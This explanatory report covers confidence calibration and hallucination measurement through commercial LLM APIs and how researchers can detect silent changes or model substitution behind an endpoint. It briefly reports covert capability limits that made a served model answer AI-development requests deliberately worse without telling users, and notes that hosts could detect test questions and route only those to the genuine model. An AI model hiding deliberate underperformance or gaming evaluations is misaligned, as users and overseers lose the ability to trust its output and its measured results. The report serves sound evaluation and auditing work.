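The two token scores had almost the same ECE but erred in opposite directions. The average score was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and above accuracy in all 20 after the original prompt. AUROC was also 19 points higher after the original prompt, so the prompt changed the order of the answers as well as the size of the scores. A researcher who used the bare question would conclude that stated confidence ranks answers better than the token score on average, while one who used the original prompt would conclude the opposite.

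Most of the difference came from the instruction in the prompt. Changing how ECE was calculated moved the gap between stated and token confidence by at most 0.027. The prompt also had an effect in models of up to 72 billion parameters, but the effect was weaker in base models, which have had no post-training. A study therefore has to release the full text that came before the answer so that others can check its token scores. Kim and Kang released their code, prompts, labels and outputs. Their experiment also required the probability of a fixed answer after a prompt that had not produced it. An API can't provide this if it returns logprobs only for the tokens it generates.

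When Kim and Kang supplied the answers themselves, the models' stated confidence barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. If nine in ten answers have the same score, temperature scaling and isotonic regression cannot separate them, and any threshold will accept or reject them all.

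Calibration also depends on language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on AfriMMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in African languages and English. In the African languages, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities, while in English the two errors were about equal. The prompts for the two measures led to different choices on 27% of the African-language questions, but the gap in ECE remained when the choices matched. The gap was small on another test, AfriXNLI.

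One method in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* combines the two approaches. It lets the model begin writing its confidence as "0." and then reads the probability of each possible next digit, so it needs access to logprobs. If "8" gets 60% and "9" gets 40%, the confidence is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.89, using the midpoint of each range. On unfamiliar questions, extra training lowered this method's Brier score from 0.312 to 0.228, where lower is better and giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25.

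### What providers still return

Few of the strongest commercial models return logprobs. OpenAI's *Changelog* states that GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, supports neither logprobs nor a custom temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove both settings unless the model's reasoning effort is "none", which Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow. The changelog's November entry for the launch of GPT-6.2 mentions neither setting and refers developers to a separate migration guide.

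Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide to using Claude through OpenAI's software, lists logprobs as ignored in requests and always empty in replies. On Claude 4.7 and later models, a temperature below 1 causes an error and anything above 1 counts as 1. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* warn that code written to set a temperature for Claude Haiku 4.5 can fail on Haiku 5.5, which came out in October.

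The clearest statement on logprobs for Google's models comes from a developer forum. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread that predates Gemini 4, J_Kvt asked why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not return logprobs when Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Someone, apparently on Google's staff, replied that this was intended and that logprobs "are no longer returned for 3.X models".

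| Models | Logprobs | Custom temperature |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Only with reasoning off |
| Claude 4.7 and later | No | No |
| Gemini 3 family | No | Depends on the model; 3.6 Flash ignores it |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | Yes |

Researchers can't request greedy decoding if they can't set a custom temperature. Ignoring the setting can do more harm than returning an error, because a script that sets the temperature to 0 will still run on Gemini 3.6 Flash, and its log will wrongly indicate greedy decoding. Even on models that accept the setting, output at temperature 0 is only "mostly deterministic", according to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*. The document also promises only a "best effort" to repeat a response when the user fixes the seed, the number that starts the random draw.

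Access can also disappear during a study. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reports that logprob requests that had worked until that day began returning an error. Users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* found that GPT-5.1 returned logprobs but several other GPT-5 models did not. A team that loses access to logprobs can no longer apply its correction or threshold to new answers, but others can still check the earlier results if the team saved the logprobs.

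### When the model changes and the threshold does not

A provider can also ruin a system's calibration while improving the model. Suppose a team tests a model on 1,000 questions and sets a confidence threshold that keeps the error rate on attempted questions at 10%. The provider then updates the model, making it slightly more accurate but much more confident. The invented figures below show what happens if the team keeps its old correction and threshold.

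| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers before applying the threshold | 700 | 720 |
| Answers that pass the threshold | 600 | 800 |
| Wrong answers among those | 60 | 160 |
| Error rate over attempted questions | 10% | 20% |
| Error rate over all questions | 6% | 16% |

Accuracy before the threshold is applied rises from 70% to 72%, so a team that tracks only accuracy would see an improvement. But the error rate on attempted questions doubles, because 200 more answers pass the threshold and half of them are wrong.

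A small fresh sample would reveal the problem. The team asks about 125 new questions of the same kind and grades the roughly 100 answers above the threshold. At the promised error rate of 10%, about 10 of these should be wrong. If 20 are wrong, chance is an unlikely explanation, since 20 or more errors would occur only about 0.2% of the time at that rate. The 95% confidence interval for the new error rate would then run from about 13% to 29%.

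With only 30 graded answers, a team that expected 3 errors would find 6 or more by chance about 7% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller change, such as a rise in the error rate from 10% to 13%, the team would need to grade more than 800 answers.

The team needs to grade only the answers above the threshold to show that the promised rate no longer holds. To choose the best new threshold, it also has to grade answers below the old one, since some of them may now be safe to show. It then needs another fresh sample to test the new threshold.

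## What can change behind a commercial API?

When a researcher sends a question to "claude-fable-5", the model's weights are only one part of the service that answers it. Other software chooses the machine that handles the question, may add text to the prompt, screens it for misuse, limits how long the model reasons and picks the tokens of the reply. The company can change any of these parts without changing the model's name, and each change can affect the measured hallucination rate.

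### From the request to the reply

A new version of the weights can change what a model knows, how readily it abstains, or both. If the new version abstains on half the questions that the old one answered wrongly and is otherwise the same, the hallucination rate over all questions halves, even though the new version knows no more than the old one. Some providers offer snapshots, which are dated versions that they say they will not alter. A snapshot keeps the weights the same, but other parts of the service may still change.

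A router decides which model or group of servers will handle each question. In February 2026, a subscriber to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, noticed that replies were slower and felt different. The user's log, posted in *Ask HN* (2026), listed GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered instead of GPT-5.3-Codex. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that OpenAI sends requests to this less capable model when an automated monitor detects signs of suspicious cyber activity. Ordinary programming often sets off the monitor, and after repeated flags OpenAI may reroute everything an account sends. Two teams can therefore request the same model on the same day and measure different ones. The response data includes the name of the model that answered, but a team that saves only the text will not have it.

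The system prompt is the easiest part to change. On May 14, 2025, someone altered the prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok to make it give a specific response on a political topic. xAI called the change unauthorized in a statement quoted by VentureBeat, and began publishing Grok's prompts. According to The Decoder (2025), Grok had been making claims about violence against white people in South Africa, and xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident that February. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, count three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates changed Grok's prompt on X. Any test that included the affected topics would have measured the effect of the new instruction as well as the model.

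A provider can also unintentionally lower performance by editing a model's instructions. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming tool, to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. The company removed the instruction after four days. A length limit could even lower a hallucination rate, since shorter answers contain fewer claims that could be false.

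According to the same report, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium on March 4 because some users were facing very long waits. It reversed the decision on April 7 after complaints. Users could raise the effort themselves, but most kept the default. Fortune (2026) reported in April that subscribers to the Pro versions of two other Claude products could not change it. Less reasoning gives a model less opportunity to catch a wrong answer, which could increase hallucinations. It could also lead the model to abstain more, so only a test can show whether the hallucination rate rises or falls. Anthropic said the API was unaffected, so a study using the API would have missed the change in Claude Code.

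Decoding defaults matter more now that many models reject or ignore a custom temperature. In the earlier coke example, if the provider lowered its default temperature from 1 to 0.5, the hallucination rate over attempted questions would fall from 37.5% to about 26%, with the same weights and the same question.

A provider can cut costs by quantizing a model, which means lowering its numerical precision by storing its weights with fewer bits. Chauvin and colleagues warn that a provider could do this without telling users. The rounding slightly shifts the probabilities of tokens. It probably wouldn't change a greedy answer when the top two tokens have probabilities of 50% and 30%, but it could when they have 40.1% and 39.9%. Individual answers can change while the hallucination rate stays the same, if as many answers become correct as become wrong. Coarser rounding can make the model worse overall.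 Different chips, compilers and software libraries can also shift the probabilities, which contributes to ordinary variation between runs.

### The faults of August 2025

Three faults in Anthropic's service show how much these lower layers can matter. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes the company's own account:

- A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for a different context length, the amount of text a model can take in. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
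- A misconfiguration on servers using Google's TPU chips corrupted the generation of tokens. It affected two Opus models on August 25–28 and Sonnet 4 from August 25 to September 2.
- A compiler bug interfered with the step that finds the most probable tokens. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The compiler bug sometimes dropped the most probable token, according to the software company Rootly. In the coke example, that would remove "24" and leave "28" at 30% and "I" at 20%. Greedy decoding would then return the false answer every time, and sampling would return it in 60% of runs instead of 30%, even though the weights would still contain the right answer.

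Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the first of these problems to August 5, about a month before the company opened a public incident. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that its own evaluations failed to capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the failed conversations. Anthropic said it never reduces quality because of demand or server load.

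A hallucination study could easily have missed the problem too. Suppose the routing error raised the share of questions answered with a hallucination from 30% to 40% among the requests it affected. Even in the worst hour, the overall rate would have risen by only 1.6 percentage points, which is less than the margin of error of almost 3 points in a test of 1,000 questions. Researchers have since developed more sensitive statistical tests for changes in a served model.

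### When a filter blocks part of the test

A safety filter is usually a separate model that checks requests and replies for signs of misuse, as defined by the provider's usage policy. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competitor). Flagged requests went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the company told users when this happened. It estimated that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the filters.

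The response to a flagged request depends on the type of access. In Anthropic's apps, a weaker model answers by default. On the API, the researcher has to turn this on, as Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains. Otherwise the API returns a refusal, which counts as a successful response and may contain no text. A script that saves only the text would then record a blank, which a grader could mistake for an abstention. Evaluation software from UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, records the refusal and its details separately.

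A filter's effect on the hallucination rate depends on what it blocks and how the blocked questions are then handled. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and 300 wrongly, and abstains on 100. A new filter then blocks 100 questions at random, and the grader counts them as abstentions. On average, the filter removes 60 correct answers, 30 wrong ones and 10 abstentions. The first two rows of the table show the result, and the other rows show the results for different filters.

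| | Correct | Wrong | Not answered | Wrong, over all questions | Over attempted questions | Over questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 600 | 300 | 100 | 30% | 33.3% | 75% |
| Blocks a random tenth | 540 | 270 | 190 | 27% | 33.3% | 58.7% |
| Blocks an error-prone subject | 580 | 230 | 190 | 23% | 28.4% | 54.8% |
| Blocks an easy subject | 505 | 295 | 200 | 29.5% | 36.9% | 59.6% |
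| Sends a random tenth to a weaker model | 585 | 315 | 100 | 31.5% | 35% | 75.9% |

With the random filter, the rate over questions not answered correctly falls by more than 16 points, although the model is no more reliable when it answers. The rate over attempted questions stays the same because the filter removes the same share of right and wrong answers. If the researcher identifies the blocked questions and excludes them, all three rates return to their original values.

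Leaving out the blocked questions doesn't make the results comparable when the filter targets a subject. The error-prone subject in the table has 100 questions, and the model had answered 20 correctly and 70 wrongly. Without them, the error rate over attempted questions falls by 5 points because the remaining questions are easier. Blocking an easy subject, with 95 correct answers and 5 wrong ones, raises the rate. To compare results from before and after such a change, a researcher has to use only the questions that got through both times.

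The last row assumes that the weaker model gets 45 of its 100 questions right and 45 wrong. So the same filter can raise the hallucination rate in an app, where another model answers instead, and lower it on the API, where the question goes unanswered.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology queries. In the company's tests, a retrained filter in August passed about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model, but it still caught topics such as virology and toxicology. A general-knowledge test with a biology section could therefore have given different results in June and September even if the weights were identical. On Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8, largely because the filter passed questions to that weaker model.

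Some filters can interfere with a hallucination study's design. Asking Fable 5 to write out its reasoning before the answer, or to put it in a separate field, can trigger a refusal because Anthropic tries to stop users from extracting that reasoning. The filters also read search results and files, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, so a source document in a faithfulness test could trigger one. In the apps, the weaker model, Opus, then stays on for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, so a researcher who asks all the questions in one chat could end up testing mostly Opus.

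### Announced updates, silent changes and withdrawals

Fable 5 changed several times under the same name in its first two months. The table draws on Anthropic's announcements, including *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and on a June report by Fortune (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic launches the model, with visible filters on some subjects and hidden limits on some AI-development requests |
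| June 10 | Anthropic says it will make the hidden limits visible |
| June 12 | Anthropic suspends the model for all users after the US government imposes export controls |
| July 1 | The model returns with a new cybersecurity filter, which flags more harmless programming requests |
| August 6 | The new biology filter takes effect on Anthropic's own platforms |

When a provider announces an update, researchers can separate their results by date, though the date may differ between platforms. When Anthropic introduced the new biology filter, the versions of Fable 5 on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds were due to get it later, so for a time the same model name could come with two different filters.

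Silent changes leave no public date for researchers to check. The hidden limits on Fable 5 were unusual because Anthropic disclosed the policy but did not plan to tell users when it applied. According to the 319-page launch document, quoted in Willison (2026), Fable 5 would still answer requests about developing frontier language models, but less effectively. Anthropic could do this by changing the prompt, adding numbers to the model's hidden states to steer it, or adjusting a small part of its weights. The response would still have come from Fable 5, so checking the model's name would not have revealed the limits.

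Anthropic expected these limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. They would hardly matter for a general test of factual recall, but they could distort a test about building AI systems. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic then agreed to send flagged requests visibly to Opus 4.8 and to give a reason for each flag on the API.

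Providers may also be unaware that they have changed a model's behavior. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic introduced a bug that made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. The bug got past code reviews and automated tests. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments made the problem hard to reproduce.

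A provider can withdraw a model altogether. *Language-Models-as-a-Service* (La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) notes that providers often replace older models, possibly with little notice, and that nobody outside can then evaluate the old version or compare it with the new one. With enough notice, a team can run both on the same questions. Fable 5's users got no notice, because the government's order took effect immediately. A team that was halfway through a study on June 12 had to wait almost three weeks and then work with a different filter.

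### Changed behavior or lost ability?

Even an obvious change in a model can be hard to interpret. In July 2023, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's models and reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many readers took this as proof that the model was getting worse.

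The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime. When they tried composite numbers, they found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". The default guess had changed from one that was right for every number in the test to one that was wrong for every number. Chen and colleagues had also found that far fewer of GPT-4's programs ran as delivered, but the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the test had not checked whether the code inside was correct. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the study showed a change in behavior but not a loss of ability.

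Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers and still found that accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, about the level of guessing. They attributed part of the drop to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when instructed to. The objection corrected the size and interpretation of the result, but the model's behavior had still changed, which could break software that relied on the March version.

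Hallucination rates can be misread in the same way. If a model's share of correct answers falls from 60% to 50% after an update, the model may have lost knowledge, or it may have started to abstain when unsure. A researcher can check whether wrong answers or abstentions increased, then repeat the questions the model newly abstained from and instruct it to guess. If it gets many of them right, it still has that knowledge.

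A result can also change while the model's answers stay the same, if the tool that scores them changes. The Perspective API is a commercial service that scores text for toxicity, and researchers have long used it to grade language models. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored old texts after the API's owners had retrained it. In a widely used set of about 100,000 prompts, the number that counted as toxic fell from 21,744 in the published data to 11,676 in February 2023.

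The retraining also changed comparisons between models. HELM, a benchmark that adds new models over time, had kept the toxicity scores from when it first tested each one. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved outputs of 37 models when HELM had been running for only about six months. The share of outputs scored as toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 moved in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place based on the same outputs.

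Published research had the same problem. One method for reducing toxicity had a published score of 33.2% (lower is better), but the same outputs scored 23.6% on the newer version of the API. A rival method that scored 28% on the newer version would appear to beat the first method's published score, even though it was worse. The API's maintainers had warned that they could not announce every update. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If those scores change, they should also rescore every earlier model, which requires having kept the models' outputs.

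## Can a researcher tell that a served model has changed?

Researchers can check a served model for changes by sending it the same prompts at different times and comparing the replies. The replies vary even when nothing has changed, so the comparison needs a statistical test.

Such a test can check whether an endpoint, meaning one model as served by one company, has changed since last month, and whether it runs the advertised model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed using the same test for both. To look for a change over time, the researcher compares today's replies with replies saved from the same endpoint. To check which model is running, the researcher usually needs replies from a trusted copy of the weights for comparison.

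Anyone can save GPT-6.2 Astra's replies in November and compare them with its replies in December, but outsiders have no copy of its weights. If a reseller offers a closed model, the owner's API can serve as the reference, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentProv*. Outsiders have no such reference when the owner serves the model.

A researcher can't reliably detect a change by asking the model what it is. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) put this question to four open models in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, and the replies gave at most the model's family and developer. Asking about size or numerical precision worked less than 5% of the time, and a system prompt could make a model give a false name.

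### Tracking logprobs

The cheapest way to look for changes over time uses logprobs. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the model the single letter "x" and request one token of output, along with the logprobs of the most likely candidates for that token. The reply itself doesn't matter, because most changes to the weights or the serving software shift the logprobs a little, even if they have nothing to do with the letter "x".

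The numbers also fluctuate when nothing has changed, because a request can land on different chips or share them with different traffic. The method therefore compares averages:

1. The researcher collects *N* replies in each of two periods. The main tests used ten per period.
2. For each token, software calculates the average logprob in each period. APIs return only the top few tokens, so if a token is missing from a reply, the software uses the lowest logprob in that reply.
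3. The test statistic is the average gap between the two periods: *S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|, where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the two averages for token *i* and *n* is the number of tokens.
4. Software pools all the replies, splits them at random into two groups of *N* and recalculates *S*. It repeats this many times. The *p*-value is the share of random splits with an *S* at least as large as the real one.

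Suppose three tokens had average logprobs of −0.50, −1.40 and −2.10 in March and −0.56, −1.30 and −2.18 in April. The gaps are 0.06, 0.10 and 0.08, so *S* is 0.08. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits reach 0.08, the *p*-value is 0.003 and chance is an unlikely explanation.

To measure how small a change the method can detect, the team made 58 altered versions of each of five open models. Some had extra training on as little as one example, while others had some of their weights removed or slightly changed. AUROC here is the chance that *S* is higher when comparing an altered model with the original than when comparing two samples from the original.

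| Method | What it compares | AUROC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs of one token after "x" | 91.5% (86.4–95.8%) | $0.14 |
| Multiple-choice test | Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 87.8% (80.2–94.4%) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text of 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 67.0% (61.2–73.1%) | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so logprob tracking may not be more accurate than the multiple-choice test, but it is over 2,000 times cheaper. The costs are based on sending each prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1's prices. At that rate, collecting a new sample of ten replies takes ten hours.

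Logprob tracking was also far more sensitive to missing weights. It reached an AUROC of 90% when the team removed about one weight in a thousand, while the multiple-choice test needed one in 16 removed and Model Equality Testing needed half. All three methods were worse at detecting changes made with LoRA, a common form of extra training that takes little compute and changes the weights much less.

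### Monitoring 189 endpoints

The low cost let the team monitor 189 endpoints at ten companies every hour for more than four months. They had no record of when the models had changed, so they set a strict threshold for reporting a change. Software compared neighboring sets of 24 hourly samples and reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. An *S* of 1.0 means a typical token's probability changed by a factor of about 2.7, so many smaller changes went unreported.

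It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.9 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were on open-weight models. Each hosting company runs its own copy of such a model with its own software and can change either, so an endpoint can change even though the model's weights are public.

Most of the endpoints served open-weight models, so a fair comparison has to account for how long the team monitored each kind. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure had 3 suspected changes in 11.3 years of combined monitoring, while the other seven companies had 34 in 31.5 years, about four times the rate. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none, but their combined monitoring time was only 6.9 years, so large changes could still occur at a rate of up to about 0.4 per endpoint per year. The result also does not cover newer OpenAI models that do not return logprobs.

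The team asked several providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025, and none confirmed one. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Some changes may have been harmless. On one endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in the tokenizer.

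The method needs logprobs, so it can't be used on most endpoints. Of the 710 endpoints the team reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to the APIs of more than 60 companies, only 23% returned logprobs. Most of the strongest models don't return them, so researchers need another method for those models.

### Watching for broken ties

In 2026, Chauvin and colleagues introduced B3IT, which needs only the model's text output. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the reply.

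A prompt whose top two tokens are tied is very sensitive to model changes at low temperature, because sampling divides the gap between their logprobs by the temperature. If a small update gives one token a lead of 0.01 in logprob, and no other token is in contention, that token's probability at temperature *T* becomes 1 / (1 + exp(−0.01 / *T*)). At a temperature of 1, this is 50.25%, and a researcher would need about 300,000 replies for an 80% chance of noticing the difference from 50%. At 0.01 it is 73%, and at 0.001 it is over 99.99%, so a handful of replies would reveal the change. Most prompts would not reveal it, because they have one clear favorite that the model returns every time at low temperature, both before and after a small update.

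Exact ties should be extremely rare, but rounding creates some, and ordinary variation between runs can change which option wins a near tie. To find border inputs, the researcher sends random one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce different replies. They then sample five of these prompts 50 times each to build a reference.

Later checks need only three replies per prompt. If two tokens are still tied, all three replies to a prompt will be the same token about a quarter of the time. This would happen by chance on all five prompts only about 0.1% of the time, so seeing it would be strong evidence of a change.

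On altered versions of nine open models, B3IT reached an AUROC of 90% with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The next-best text-only method reached 61% at the same cost. B3IT sends 15 requests an hour, while logprob tracking sends one and costs $0.14 a year.

The team found border inputs on 78% of 131 live endpoints, all of them fairly cheap to use. In a separate test, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog directly corroborates one of these, in which the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a newer model with 14 billion parameters. A researcher who recorded only the requested name would have attributed the new model's hallucinations to the old one.

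B3IT also has trouble with the strongest closed models. It needs a low temperature, which GPT-6 Astra and recent Claude models do not allow, and access to the first token that the model generates. On two endpoints, the search failed because the API hid the model's reasoning.

In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) avoid the temperature problem by asking models for short strings of random digits or coin flips. Models are bad at producing random strings, and each has its own biases, which show most clearly at a temperature near 1 and disappear under greedy decoding. On 17 models available through OpenRouter, the method identified the correct model 68% of the time from a single reply and 98% of the time from 32. It was designed to identify substitutes, but a researcher could also use it to compare new strings with ones saved earlier from the same endpoint.

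### Is it the advertised model?

Some resellers charge for one model and serve another. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a reseller that charged OpenAI's official price for GPT-5, although the replies matched those of GLM-4-9B, a cheap open model.

Early evidence of differences between hosts came from Gao and colleagues, who tested 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024. Nine companies were serving four of Meta's Llama models. The test collected about ten replies per prompt from each endpoint and from Meta's published weights, then compared the replies character by character:

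distance = (average match within the reference) + (average match within the endpoint) − 2 × (average match between the two).

If two replies to the same prompt match at 30% of positions when both come from the reference, 32% when both come from the endpoint, and 28% when one comes from each, the distance is 0.30 + 0.32 − 2 × 0.28 = 0.06. If the models are identical, the expected distance is zero.

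The test found that 11 of the 31 endpoints differed from Meta's weights, even though the researchers accepted either of two common levels of numerical precision. Perplexity's endpoints failed for every model tested. On one task, its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But its replies were unusually similar to one another, so a different decoding setting could explain part of the gap.

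A difference from the reference doesn't prove that a host swapped the model. When Zhang and colleagues compared companies serving the same open model, they could tell 14 of 15 pairs apart. They attribute this to differences in numerical precision and low-level software. Tests can also flag tiny differences in formatting. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that the character-matching test rejected one host's copy of Mistral-7B every time because the API left out the space at the start of each reply. Once they put the space back, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

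Hidden system prompts cause similar false alarms. Wang and colleagues tested five small models with three harmless system prompts, the shortest a single space, and left the models' weights unchanged. The character-matching test wrongly reported a different model in 10 of 15 cases, and the test by Zhu and colleagues did so in 8. Wang and colleagues instead offer the model several equivalent tools, such as three calendars, and record which one it chooses. This method raised only one false alarm. It also found no difference between nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter and the same models on OpenAI's API.

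### Allowing for honest differences

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that allows for differences between honest hosts. These hosts choose different temperatures, limits on unlikely tokens, repetition penalties and default system prompts, often without documenting them. Such choices tend to shift all of a host's replies together. If a dishonest host sends one request in ten to a cheaper model, only those replies should stand out.

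The test works as follows:

1. The researcher sends 200 ordinary prompts to the endpoint and saves one reply to each.
2. The researcher runs every reply through a trusted copy of the advertised model. For each token, software calculates the surprisal (the negative of its logprob) and subtracts the average surprisal that the model would expect at that point.
3. Software adds up these differences over the reply and divides by their expected standard deviation. The result, *z*, is near zero for a typical reply and large for one that the advertised model would be unlikely to write.
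4. Software repeats the calculation at temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the one at which the *z* scores add up to nearly zero. This removes most of the shift that affects all replies.
5. The researcher counts the replies with *z* above 3 and compares the count with a threshold.

To set the threshold, the team ran the advertised model themselves under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each one, they found the count that an honest host would exceed only 5% of the time. They then used the highest of these counts, which was between 5 and 8 replies out of 200. The configurations with penalties were essential because, without them, the test flagged the developer of Qwen, one of the two models tested, in 27% of trials on short replies.

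The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 ordinary endpoints serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. This figure depends on the team's judgment that the hosts were honest, which they based on the hosts' documentation, the hosts' published information about each endpoint and a short test of the temperature setting.

The table shows the test's power, or chance of detecting a substitution, when a host sends 10% of requests for Qwen3.8-27B to another model. Short replies were limited to 30 tokens and generated at a fixed temperature, while long ones were limited to 400 tokens and generated with the host's default settings.

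| Substitute | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

The test easily detects a model from another developer but can miss the previous release of the same model. When that release came from the developer's own platform, the test's power on long replies never exceeded 7%, even with 400 requests, a quarter of them substituted. This matters for hallucination research because two releases can write in a similar style but abstain at different rates.

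The test also flagged some unusual hosts. One endpoint adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of trials on short replies and 99% on long ones. Six Gemma endpoints that used 4-bit weights or ignored the temperature setting passed the test on short replies, but it flagged them in 2% to 53% of trials on long ones.

Even a correct pass doesn't mean that two hosts will produce the same hallucination rate, because the legitimate configurations include different temperatures, system prompts and lower-precision weights, all of which can affect the rate. *API-TAIL* tests whether customers get the model they paid for, but researchers studying hallucination also need to know whether the conditions stayed the same.

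The number of requests needed to detect a substitute model depends on how often it answers and how distinctive its replies are. If it answers a share ε of requests and a share *q* of its replies are unmistakable, the chance of seeing at least one such reply in *m* requests is 1 − (1 − ε*q*)^*m*. If ε is 10% and *q* is 50%, 59 requests give a 95% chance. If none of its replies are unmistakable, the researcher has to detect a small shift in the averages. According to Zhang and colleagues, halving ε then roughly quadruples the number of requests needed.

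Cai and colleagues note that a host could also cheat by recognizing well-known test questions and sending only those to the genuine model. Testing with ordinary prompts makes this harder, but firm proof of which model produced a reply would require the provider's cooperation.

### A routine for a hallucination study

A positive result from any of these tests does not show whether the hallucination rate has changed. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between versions of a model with the difference in their accuracy on programming tasks, and the distance explained only 39% of the variation. Sometimes the distance was large because two versions both failed nearly every task but wrote different wrong answers.

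A test can also stay silent while the rate moves. For example, a prompt like "x" would not reveal a change in Claude Fable 5's biology filter. A study therefore needs a sensitive test for changes and also a fixed set of anchor questions, which the team asks again to measure the rate directly. A reasonable routine has four steps:

1. **Before collecting data,** the team chooses the most sensitive test that its access allows. This is logprob tracking if the API returns logprobs, or border inputs if it accepts a low temperature. Otherwise, the team can save about ten replies to each of 25 short prompts and some strings of random digits. It also sets aside perhaps 500 anchor questions of the same kinds as those in the study, asks them once and grades the answers.
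2. **Over the next few days,** the team repeats the change test at different hours to learn how much the results normally vary, then sets a threshold. With 30 independent checks at a *p*-value threshold of 0.05, there would be a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. A threshold of 0.05 / 30, or about 0.0017, keeps that chance below 5%.
3. **During data collection,** the team runs the change test at the start and end of each session. It asks the study's questions in random order and alternates between models, so that a change doesn't affect only one subject or distort a comparison unnoticed.
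4. **After collecting data,** the team runs the change test and asks the anchor questions one last time, even if there was no alarm.

If the test indicates a change, the team should pause and repeat it with new replies. It should also check for a trivial cause, such as a missing space, and look at the model name in the API's replies and the provider's changelog. If the shift persists, the team should ask the anchor questions again with the same prompt, settings and grading rules.

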